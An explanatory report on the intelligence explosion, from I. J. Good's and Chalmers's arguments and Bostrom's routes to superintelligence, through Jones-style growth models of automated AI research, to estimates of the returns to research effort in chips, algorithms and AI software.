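# Pathways to an intelligence explosion and what could slow or stop one

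## What is an intelligence explosion, and what could cause one?

An intelligence explosion is a feedback process in which gains in intelligence speed up further gains, until advances that would have taken years arrive in months. The idea is about sixty years old, and for most of that time it was a subject for philosophers and futurists. But AI research is itself intellectual work, and AI systems have started to do it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, which was not true a year earlier.

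By definition, an intelligence explosion could happen without computers. It requires minds that can improve themselves or make better minds, and the improved minds must be better at doing this. Genetic enhancement, brain scanning, brain implants and large organisations all fit the definition in principle, and people have proposed each as a route. Most of the disagreement is about how much each round of improvement adds, and how much harder or slower the next round is.

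### Good's argument and the gap in it

The classic statement comes from the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). His reasoning goes like this:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can.
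3. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so that machine can design something better than itself.
4. The new machine is in the same position as its designer was, and the sequence continues, leaving human intelligence far behind.

I. J. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

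The argument shows, at most, that there is always a better machine to design. It doesn't show how much better that machine would be, or how much time and effort designing it would take. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) fills this gap with an explicit premise, the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers it the argument's most crucial assumption and the most promising one to challenge.

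He illustrates how it could fail with a series of shrinking gains, in which a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in the series is better than its designer, so Good's reasoning holds at each step, but the total improvement over the infinite series is only about 21%. If each generation instead improved on the last by 10%, the forty-ninth would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point.

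The thesis could fail if returns diminish, if intelligence has a ceiling, or if greater intelligence does not reliably bring greater design ability. Chalmers replies that the thesis need not hold indefinitely, since a hundred or so generations of proportional gains could be enough. His conclusion also assumes that no "defeaters" intervene, by which he means disasters, a lack of will to continue, or active prevention.

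Intelligence is also hard to measure. Steady percentage growth on one scale may look much less impressive on another, such as a logarithmic one, and there is no natural unit to determine which scale is right. Chalmers suggests avoiding the notion of "intelligence" and considering specific abilities instead, such as programming. If better programmers can build systems that program better still, and if some reasoning ability we care about rises along with programming ability, then that reasoning ability will explode too, whatever intelligence turns out to be.

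Sceptics dispute the growth assumption. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that it is scientifically implausible and that its leading philosophical defenders have not overcome the reasons for doubt. Economists who take the prospect of an explosion seriously agree that Good reached his conclusion too quickly. According to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an explosion may not follow even when machines can do all the design work, because ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short. Whether the proportionality thesis holds is therefore an empirical question, and the answer could differ between kinds of mind.

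### Feedback loops and the shape of growth

A feedback loop exists when a system's output later becomes one of its inputs. Such loops are common. For example, better computer chips run better chip-design software, which is used to design the next chips, but this isn't considered an explosion.

The strength of the loop is what matters. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading-group guide to a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives a rough example. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Google's staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching the web, so the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, and Google's next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. This loop is real but far too weak to notice. It would be much stronger if Google's products did nearly all of its employees' work.

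AI research may be moving towards that second situation. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems. They estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's present computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. If research were fully automated, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply this workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

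A feedback loop can produce several kinds of growth. Exponential growth adds the same percentage in every period, like savings earning a fixed rate of interest, so each doubling takes as long as the last. In faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage rises over time, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

The extreme case is what Chalmers calls a speed explosion, an argument he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose AI designers double the speed of computers after every two years of their own working time, and suppose they run on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then think twice as fast, though no more cleverly, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, but physical limits would stop the process well before then. Mathematicians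 call the end point, the date at which the curve becomes vertical, a singularity, though the word has also become a loose name for any intelligence explosion.

Growth can outpace every exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that common models conflate these two cases. A quantity that starts at 10 and squares itself each year goes to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, then 10 quadrillion, but there is no year in which it becomes infinite. The difference depends on what Ord calls the generation time, the time one full turn of the loop takes. It stays at one year in the squaring example but shrinks towards zero in Solomonoff's. Without that shrinking, no amount of improvement per turn makes the curve vertical.

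### Compute and software progress

AI developers use computing power, or "compute", in three ways. Training compute builds a model. Inference compute runs the finished model, so it determines how many copies can work at once. Experiment compute tests research ideas before a company uses them in a full training run. A company might have enough inference compute to run a million AI researchers but too little experiment compute to test their ideas.

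Software progress means improvements in algorithms, data and methods that achieve the same capability with less compute. One way to measure it is by the compute needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms reduced this compute by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 per year.

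For a developer, such a gain is much like having more chips, so researchers multiply physical compute by software efficiency and call the product effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates its growth from rough trends over the past decade. Each year, computing per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by 3. Multiplied together, these increase effective compute about 11 times a year, which the report rounds down to 10. Ten more years at that rate would mean ten billion times as much effective compute, although the report stresses that each of the three figures is uncertain.

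Software improvements can feed back into AI research much faster than hardware improvements. A company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, while putting a better chip to use requires manufacturing and construction that often take years. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on an explosion driven by software alone. They name four frictions that could slow it: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take time, such as long training runs.

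### Three definitions, one set of events

Researchers define "intelligence explosion" differently, so people who agree about what is happening in AI can still disagree about whether it is one. Chan and colleagues use the term for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use it much more strictly, to mean AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for a milder condition, in which AI systems are enough to keep progress speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute.

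"Recursive self-improvement" is an even looser term, and writers often use it as though it meant the same thing. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, others only to one that has fully automated the process. Ord uses it very broadly, including cases where humans still do almost all the work, where an AI system builds a new system instead of altering itself, and where the gains soon taper off.

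For example, suppose AI capability has been rising tenfold every year on some agreed scale, and AI systems then start doing the research.

| What happens next | Explosion for Chan and colleagues? | Explosion for Cunningham and colleagues? | Recursive self-improvement for Ord? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each tenfold gain takes ten months instead of twelve | No | No | Yes |
| Five tenfold gains take two months each, then the old pace returns | Yes | No | Yes |
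| The next tenfold gain takes six months, and each one after it half as long as the last, without end | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the middle row, five years of advances arrive in ten months and capability becomes 100,000 times higher, which would presumably be among the largest events in history. It does not meet the strict definition of an explosion, because the increase is finite. It is not much of a self-sustaining acceleration either, since the pace jumps once and then stays level.

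The strict definition is useful in mathematics, where it picks out a clear class of equations, but nobody could ever observe an explosion that met it. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes capability will actually become infinite. The usual view is that such a model fits for a while, perhaps over an enormous range of capability, and then breaks down. People could check whether an explosion had met the looser definition by looking at how long the advances took, but they would still argue about the answer, because it depends on a guess about how long the same advances would otherwise have taken.

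### Bostrom's five routes and his rule for speed

Most later discussion of routes to superintelligence starts from the list in Bostrom's book. He defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, another guide in the same series, lists his five routes as artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations.

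Whole brain emulation is probably the least familiar of these. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, Bostrom described preserving a brain, cutting it into thin slices and scanning them with microscopes. Software would use the scans to map the connections between neurons, combine the map with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a powerful computer. He thought this would require very sophisticated technology but no deep new theory.

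An intelligence explosion requires improved minds to speed up the next improvement, so reaching superintelligence by one of these routes is not enough. Some routes are better suited to that feedback than others. Chalmers observes that emulating a brain more accurately does not make it smarter. Emulations would have to speed up further improvement in another way, for example by running on faster hardware, working in large groups or having their design deliberately changed. Enhanced human brains could discover further enhancements, but he suspects they would be at best a first stage, because living tissue limits their speed and architecture.

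Bostrom also proposed a rule for how fast any of this would go, which *Superintelligence 6* gives as follows:

**rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance**

Optimization power is the effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to improve the system by a given amount. If optimization power and recalcitrance both double, progress continues at the same pace. If optimization power doubles but recalcitrance triples, progress slows to two-thirds of its earlier pace. In Chalmers's shrinking series, recalcitrance grows faster than optimization power.

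Bostrom uses the word "crossover" for the point beyond which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from other people's work on it. Past that point, each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next, which increases the top of the fraction. The bottom of the fraction differs from route to route. The table below gives Bostrom's judgements about it, and the middle column describes how each route might form a feedback loop.

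| Route | How the loop might close | Bostrom's view of recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | AI systems design better AI systems | Hard to judge; very low if only one key insight is missing |
| Whole brain emulation | Emulated researchers improve the software and hardware they run on | Hard to judge; probably falls after the first human emulation, then rises |
| Biological cognition | Smarter people find better ways to enhance people | Rises steeply for health and diet; for genetic methods falls, then rises, with growth held back by the time children take to mature |
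| Brain-computer interfaces | People with implants design better implants | Not rated separately; he thought the route unlikely to produce superintelligence |
| Networks and organisations | Better-organised groups find better tools and ways to organise | High for organisations, perhaps moderate for the internet |

Bostrom concluded that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, though he did not exclude decades or longer. The argument for this is weaker than the equation makes it look. *Superintelligence 6* calls the equation true by definition, so the argument depends entirely on claims about how its two terms will change, and the guide finds the case unconvincing. A comment below the guide makes what seems the best objection, that effort on promising technologies often increases, but that it would take much more for a single project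 to contribute more to its own progress than the rest of the world does. The equation also can't be tested as it stands, because neither term has a unit. Recent economic models replace the terms with measurable quantities.

Progress on one route can also speed up others. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a diagram of the book's argument, has arrows from biological enhancement and networks to AI and brain emulation. Bostrom expected biological enhancement by itself to produce only a weak form of superintelligence. Its larger effect might be indirect, since smarter people would make faster progress in computer science, and machines would therefore overtake them sooner. He still favoured enhancement because he thought it would put more competent people in charge of the transition.

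### DeepMind's four routes from human-level AI

By 2026 the AI companies were asking a narrower question. Genewein and colleagues begin at the point where artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at roughly human level, already exists. They ask how it might become superintelligence, which they picture as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. Biology drops out of the list, and four routes remain, which can run side by side:

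- **Scaling** continues the present approach with more compute, larger models and more data.
- **Paradigm shifts** replace today's methods with new ones, such as a different architecture or way of learning.
- **Collectives** of many AI agents become superintelligent as a group, by design or through something like a market, even if no single member does. This is Bostrom's networks route with machines in place of people.
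- **Recursive improvement** has AI systems contribute to AI research, which leads to better systems that contribute more.

Of the four, only recursive improvement is a feedback loop by definition. Scaling can continue with investors' money, and human researchers could find a new paradigm without AI's help. However, a strong loop would speed up the other three, and success with any of them would strengthen the loop by producing AI systems that are better at research.

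Genewein and colleagues also split recursive improvement into three mechanisms. AI systems can improve the code and designs of their successors, as genetic evolution changed the human brain. They can produce data, tools and proofs that later systems learn from, as people learn from the culture they inherit. Or they can specialise and divide up the work, then put the resources they save into more specialists. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, is a well-known example of the data mechanism. It played against itself, trained on the results and reached superhuman strength while its underlying design stayed fixed. But every board game ends with a clear result, which gave AlphaZero an unambiguous signal to learn from. General intelligence has no comparable signal, and Genewein and colleagues consider this one of the likelier reasons a loop in AI research might stall.

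The report's forecasts for recursive improvement are cautious because there is no historical precedent to extrapolate from, whereas analysts can extend scaling trends from a decade of data. The forecasts allow for anything from hyperbolic growth to gains that taper off fairly quickly.

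## When does self-improvement speed up, and when does it fade?

Most recent models of an AI feedback loop start from an equation the economist Charles Jones wrote in 1995 to explain growth in economies where people do the research. Its two parameters describe how much extra researchers help and how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if the first parameter is larger and fades if the second is.

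### Jones's equation for research

Earlier growth models had predicted that economies with more researchers would grow at a faster rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this, and he modified the models to fit. In the notation that Chan and colleagues use for AI, his equation is:

**dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ**

A is the level of technology, which for AI means software quality, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. E is research effort, for now the number of human researchers.

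The parameter λ (lambda) measures how much research speeds up when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. If λ is 0.7, they make them only about 1.6 times as fast because some of them duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes".

The parameter β (beta) describes how ideas get harder to find as a field advances, or "fishing out". Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

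**growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β**

If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate unless effort rises to compensate. With a fixed number of researchers, growth therefore slows towards zero. To keep growth steady, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so technology ends up growing λ/β times as fast as the research workforce. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. If r is 1.4 and the workforce grows by 1% a year, technology grows by about 1.4% a year.

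That is why Jones concluded that long-run growth depends on population growth. The abstract of his 2022 article, listed in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, describes the long-run growth rate as the degree of increasing returns multiplied by the growth rate of research effort. Better technology has helped populations grow, but a better algorithm does not quickly increase the number of human researchers.

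### Letting AI do the research

It could produce more AI researchers, however. If an improvement halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. Chan and colleagues therefore assume that, under full automation, E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

**dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)**, where c = k^λ

**growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)**

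Doubling A now doubles the workforce, which multiplies the rate of discovery by 2^λ, but it also makes further ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls, although the software never stops improving. Ord points out that this continued improvement is a by-product of the formula, in which diminishing returns can slow progress indefinitely but cannot halt it.

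Ord also uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, which differs from λ/β, though both pass 1 when λ = β. Here r always means λ/β.

### How many researchers could the compute run?

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the automated workforce in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. The rest is division:

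**10^13 tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10^5) tokens per researcher-day = 2 × 10^7 researchers**

That is 20 million. They allow for the tokens per researcher-day to be off by a factor of ten in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million.

The method comes from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, an October 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends. Its central estimate was 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Much of the uncertainty is about how many tokens equal a day of human work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens over a working day. But on software tasks from the AI evaluation organisation METR, OpenAI's GPT-5 model needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do what a person does in a day. A cruder method, which divides OpenAI's computing power by that of a human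 brain, gives about 100,000 workers.

Epoch AI counted workers only for the tasks that AI systems could already do. Chan and colleagues' figure of 20 million researchers depends on expert-level systems costing about as much to run as today's. If the first expert-level systems need a hundred times as many tokens for the same work, the figure falls to 200,000, which would still be far more researchers than any AI company employs.

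The size of this workforce affects only the constant c in the equation, so it changes how fast the loop starts but not whether the loop then accelerates.

### Seventeen months, or nine years

Chan and colleagues average published estimates of λ and β from three subfields of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. The estimates have wide ranges, but their central values make a good worked example.

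Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before. For the first doubling, they use the present pace, at which software improvements alone double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months or so. The growth rate has risen tenfold after about 8.5 doublings. Rounding up to nine, the total time is:

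**4.5 months × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months**

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

If λ drops to 0.7 and everything else stays the same, λ − β becomes −0.31 and each doubling takes 24% longer than the last. The table compares these two cases with the borderline case, where λ equals β.

| Doubling of software quality | λ = 1.40 (r ≈ 1.4) | λ = 1.01 (r = 1) | λ = 0.7 (r ≈ 0.7) |
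|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 4.5 months | 5.6 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 4.5 months | 6.9 months |
| Sixth | 1.1 months | 4.5 months | 13 months |
| Ninth | 0.5 months | 4.5 months | 25 months |
| All nine | 17 months | 40 months | 111 months |

After 17 months, software quality has risen 512-fold (nine doublings) in the accelerating case and eightfold in the fading one. The fading case also completes nine doublings, but takes more than nine years. The two would be hard to tell apart early on. The second doubling takes 3.4 months in the accelerating case and 5.6 in the fading one, a difference that could easily be lost in a noisy measure of software quality.

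If the doubling times in the accelerating column kept shrinking by the same proportion, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months, and all those after the ninth would take less than two months in total. The equation has surely stopped describing real research by then, and probably well before.

Acceleration could also stop because λ and β need not stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of model training than others, which they think will probably produce temporary "growth spurts". Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient. The total compute needed falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency not quite doubles, and further work on the same step would save almost nothing. Some parts also have little room to improve. If the code that runs calculations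 on the chips already reaches half of its theoretical maximum efficiency, it can improve by at most a factor of two.

### The trouble with λ above 1

A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes discoveries come 2.6 times as fast, so each researcher becomes more productive when more of them work at once. The usual assumption is the opposite. Ord gives Jones's equation with λ no higher than 1, as does Tadepalli (2026) in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, on the grounds that researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work.

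Perhaps AI researchers did help each other more than they got in each other's way. But compute grew rapidly over the same years as the workforce, and Chan and colleagues warn that estimates from this period may credit research effort with some gains that came from more compute. That explanation seems at least as likely to me, and it would mean that the estimate of r is too high as well.

The size of λ matters even if the ratio λ/β is right, because the ratio determines only whether progress accelerates. How quickly it accelerates depends on λ − β. If r is 1.4, with λ at 0.7 and β at about 0.5, progress still accelerates, but each doubling takes 87% as long as the last instead of 76%, and the tenfold speed-up arrives after about 32 months instead of 17.

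A high λ causes a worse problem at the moment of automation. The 17-month example starts at today's pace, so it leaves out the jump in effort when millions of AI researchers join a few thousand human ones. If the workforce grew a thousandfold overnight, with λ at 1.40, the rate of discovery would rise about 16,000-fold and software quality would double in 12 minutes. Even with λ at 0.7, it would double in about a day. Automation would presumably arrive more gradually, but the calculation shows that the formula can give implausible results when effort changes by a large factor.

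Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the problem is the E^λ term itself, because it implies that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast, whatever the value of λ. In his example, a robot factory hires a huge number of today's engineers, with today's tools. Its productivity would not double within ten minutes, because people have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually over several rounds. Doubling all of an ordinary factory's inputs, including its workers, machines and land, at least doubles its output because the factory can do the same things twice, but a second copy of the same research paper adds no value.

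His alternative is to limit effective research effort to whichever is scarcer, the researchers themselves or the "parallelization technology" that lets them divide up work and combine the results. Software for coordinating teams of AI agents is one example. What happens after automation then depends on how fast this technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard result holds.
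- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technology being researched, there is still an explosion, though a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything earlier ones knew, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time gain. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

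The objection is convincing for very large workforces, but it doesn't establish how large a workforce can get before extra workers stop helping, and hardly anyone has studied that. Trammell proposes testing this by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period.

### Faster than exponential, but never vertical

In Jones's equation, any growth faster than exponential makes A infinite at a finite date. Ord shows that this follows from the choice of formula, which always makes the speed of improvement a power of A.

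A growth curve goes vertical if it takes a finite time to climb from its starting level to infinity. If dA/dt = f(A), a small gain dA takes time dA/f(A), so the total time is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. This integral is finite when f(A) = A², so the curve goes vertical, but infinite when f(A) = A, which gives exponential growth.

Between these lies a case that the power formula leaves out:

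**dA/dt = A × log A**

Here the percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is infinite, so A never becomes infinite in finite time. Instead, A squares itself at regular intervals, as in the earlier squaring example. Research might follow this pattern if A were the number of AI researchers and they learned a little from each other, so that each one's productivity rose with the logarithm of their number. Ord admits that this requires narrow conditions, since a small amount of duplication or fishing out would prevent it.

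His more important correction concerns the generation time. In Jones's equation, a turn of the loop takes no time, so every improvement contributes to research immediately. In practice, developers have to train, test and deploy a new system first.

The 17-month example changes if λ and β stay the same but the developer can put better AI researchers to work only once every three months. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can already take that long. The workforce stays fixed within each quarter and then jumps. Software quality rises by a factor of 1.4 in the first quarter and 3.5 in the ninth, and the tenfold speed-up comes after about 27 months. At month 18, software is about 18 times as good as at the start, compared with nearly 2,000 times without the delay. The asymptote at 19 months also disappears, because only finitely many quarters come before any given date and each adds a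 finite amount to A, so A can't become infinite.

Now suppose that the first generation takes 12 months, each later one takes 10% less time than the last, and every generation adds the same ten points to some capability score. The generation times add up to 12 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 120 months, so infinitely many generations fit into ten years, and the score passes every finite level before the ten years are up.

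The generation time also has to shrink quickly enough. If successive generations took 12 months, 6, 4, 3 and so on, their length would approach zero, but their total would grow without limit, so the curve would never have a vertical asymptote. Ord proves that when self-improvement happens in separate steps, a vertical asymptote requires both that the generation times have a finite total and that the gains have an infinite one.

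This makes the generation time different from the doubling time, which analysts report more often. In the example with quarterly updates, the doubling time keeps falling while the generation time stays at three months. A shrinking doubling time is evidence that growth is faster than exponential, but neither it nor a rising growth rate shows that the curve is heading for an asymptote. Ord points out that a measure could grow by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and continue that way for ever without becoming infinite.

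He thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are already fast. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) in seconds, but the gains would probably run out soon if the model stayed the same. Improving the main training process takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades.

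If each generation of AI takes some minimum time to develop and improves on the last by a constant percentage, Ord expects the explosion to go through phases. Growth starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. It becomes faster than exponential while automation shortens the time between generations, then settles into a much steeper exponential at machine speed, and finally flattens as it nears an upper limit. He does not find this reassuring, because even if AI only made research ten times as fast and never changed the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the earlier pace.

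### More labour or more intelligence?

Setting E = kA turned Jones's equation into a model of an intelligence explosion by replacing the number of human researchers with the number of AI researchers. Here A measures how efficiently a system runs, so every gain in A means more copies of a researcher of the same quality. Ord calls the result a labour explosion and says that a model of growing intelligence itself is still missing.

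Chan and colleagues also consider a second version, in which A measures how efficiently a developer can train systems, so that gains produce smarter systems instead of more copies. The equation stays the same only if research effort rises in proportion to the gain, an assumption they call "potentially questionable." *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) cites a rough estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in effective compute might correspond to 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. More copies and faster thinking together account for a factor of 4,000. For research effort to have risen in proportion, the improvement in quality would have to account for the remaining factor of 250, and nobody knows how to check whether it does.

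Quality and numbers may not even trade off at a fixed rate. Tadepalli points out that, in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible and replaces the single measure A with two, efficiency and capability. Efficiency is research output per unit of compute on tasks that AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks that it can do at all.

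In his model, neither efficiency nor capability improvements can sustain an explosion alone. Improving efficiency has the same effect as adding AI researchers, but if capability lags, people still have to do the remaining tasks, which slows overall progress. Improving capability spreads the same AI workforce over more tasks without adding to it. Long-run progress depends on whichever of the two is slower relative to what acceleration requires.

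Ord's conclusion is more permissive. He treats the labour explosion as something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves smarter, and would presumably do so whenever that helped more. The two views are compatible because they start from different points. Ord's bound applies once AI can match people at every research task. Until then, more copies of a system don't help with the tasks it can't do.

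Even if A did explode, other abilities might not. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that AI needs to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and only the narrow ones enter the condition for acceleration. Algorithms, like much of mathematics and programming, are comparatively easy to test, so AI could improve explosively in these areas while progress elsewhere still depended on scarce data. Some measures can also become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before it makes a mistake, which becomes infinite if the system gets every task of that kind right.

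## How quickly do ideas in AI research get harder to find?

Economists can estimate r without knowing λ and β separately, by dividing a technology's steady growth rate by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. For computer chips, both rates are fairly well known. For AI, researchers must use rough stand-ins, and their estimates of r range from well below 1 to about 4.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

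Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of people researching it. If a thousand researchers once produced 5% growth a year and it now takes two thousand to produce the same growth, research productivity has halved. They counted researchers by dividing spending on research and development by the wages of skilled workers.

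The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The industry kept up that pace from 1971 to 2014, but by the end it needed more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start.

Ideas about chips clearly got harder to find, yet r was high. Over those 43 years, transistor density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, so r was about 5. The eighteenfold fall in productivity means little without knowing how much chips improved over the same period, which was about three-million-fold. If the same extra effort had improved chips only tenfold, r would have been about 0.8.

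In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson cite similar figures for computing hardware, about 7 over its history and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. They suspect both are somewhat too high. Progress in hardware did not lead to an explosion, because people rather than AI did the research.

These figures also cover more than labour, since research spending buys equipment as well as researchers' time, as Chan and colleagues point out. If the number of AI researchers grows while the hardware stays fixed, the relevant r is the one for labour alone, which is lower.

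### From chess programs to language models

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) applied this kind of analysis to software. Epoch AI notes in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, its summary of the paper, that detailed records of software research are rare. Computer chess is an exception, because ratings track the strength of chess programs over time.

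The central estimate for chess is 0.8, which is below the threshold. The others are higher:

- 1.1 for linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints
- 1.4 for computer vision
- 1.6 for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), where the measure is how much data a system needs
- 3.5 for programs that solve Boolean satisfiability problems, a class of logic puzzles

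For computer vision, the number of researchers in the field is a proxy for effort, and the compute needed to train a system to a given accuracy is a proxy for output. The 90% range for r, the returns to research effort, is 0.8 to 2.4. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, concludes that returns in software may be high enough for faster-than-exponential growth but that the evidence is not conclusive. Chess, the field with the best data, has the lowest r. This counts slightly against an explosion, although chess programs are not much like the systems that would automate AI research.

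Eth and Davidson also made a very rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on problems with large datasets, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. These rates give an r of about 4, which they advise treating especially cautiously.

Their own best guess for AI software was 1 to 4. They reached it by raising the measured values by up to a factor of two for improvements made after a model's main training, and plausibly by another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency measures miss. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which hardware stops growing. These adjustments are all judgement calls, and each is about as large as the gap between the measured values and the threshold.

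The worked example of a 17-month acceleration uses estimates from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers in each field as a proxy for effort and published estimates of software progress as the measure of output. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Language models have the highest, and their 90% interval, 1.07 to 3.21, is the only one entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

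These intervals are based on less data than their decimal places suggest. For each field, Ho and Whitfill had one average growth rate for software rather than yearly measurements, so they had to assume steady progress. Their statistical method also starts from loose assumptions under which exponential growth, where r equals 1, is the typical outcome. With so little data, an estimate near 1 may partly reflect those assumptions.

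They also tried a second approach, which replaces papers with the staff and compute of a single company, OpenAI, from 2022 to 2025. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency in the field tripled. In natural logarithms, which make the rates easy to combine, those are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. Compute accounted for roughly two-thirds of research spending, so it gets two-thirds of the weight:

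**growth of research effort ≈ (0.67 × 1.3) + (0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 1.15**

**r ≈ 1.1 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.96**

Cunningham and colleagues get almost the same answer with rounder numbers. They assume software efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year, so r is 1.

| Source | Field | Stand-in for effort | Stand-in for output | Central r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | Computer chips | Research spending divided by wages | Transistor density | About 5 |
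| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | Number of researchers | Training compute for a given accuracy | 1.4 |
| Eth and Davidson | Algorithms in general | Programmers and graduates | Efficiency of the median class | About 4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Three fields of AI | Published papers | Average rate of software progress | 1.2 to 1.9 |
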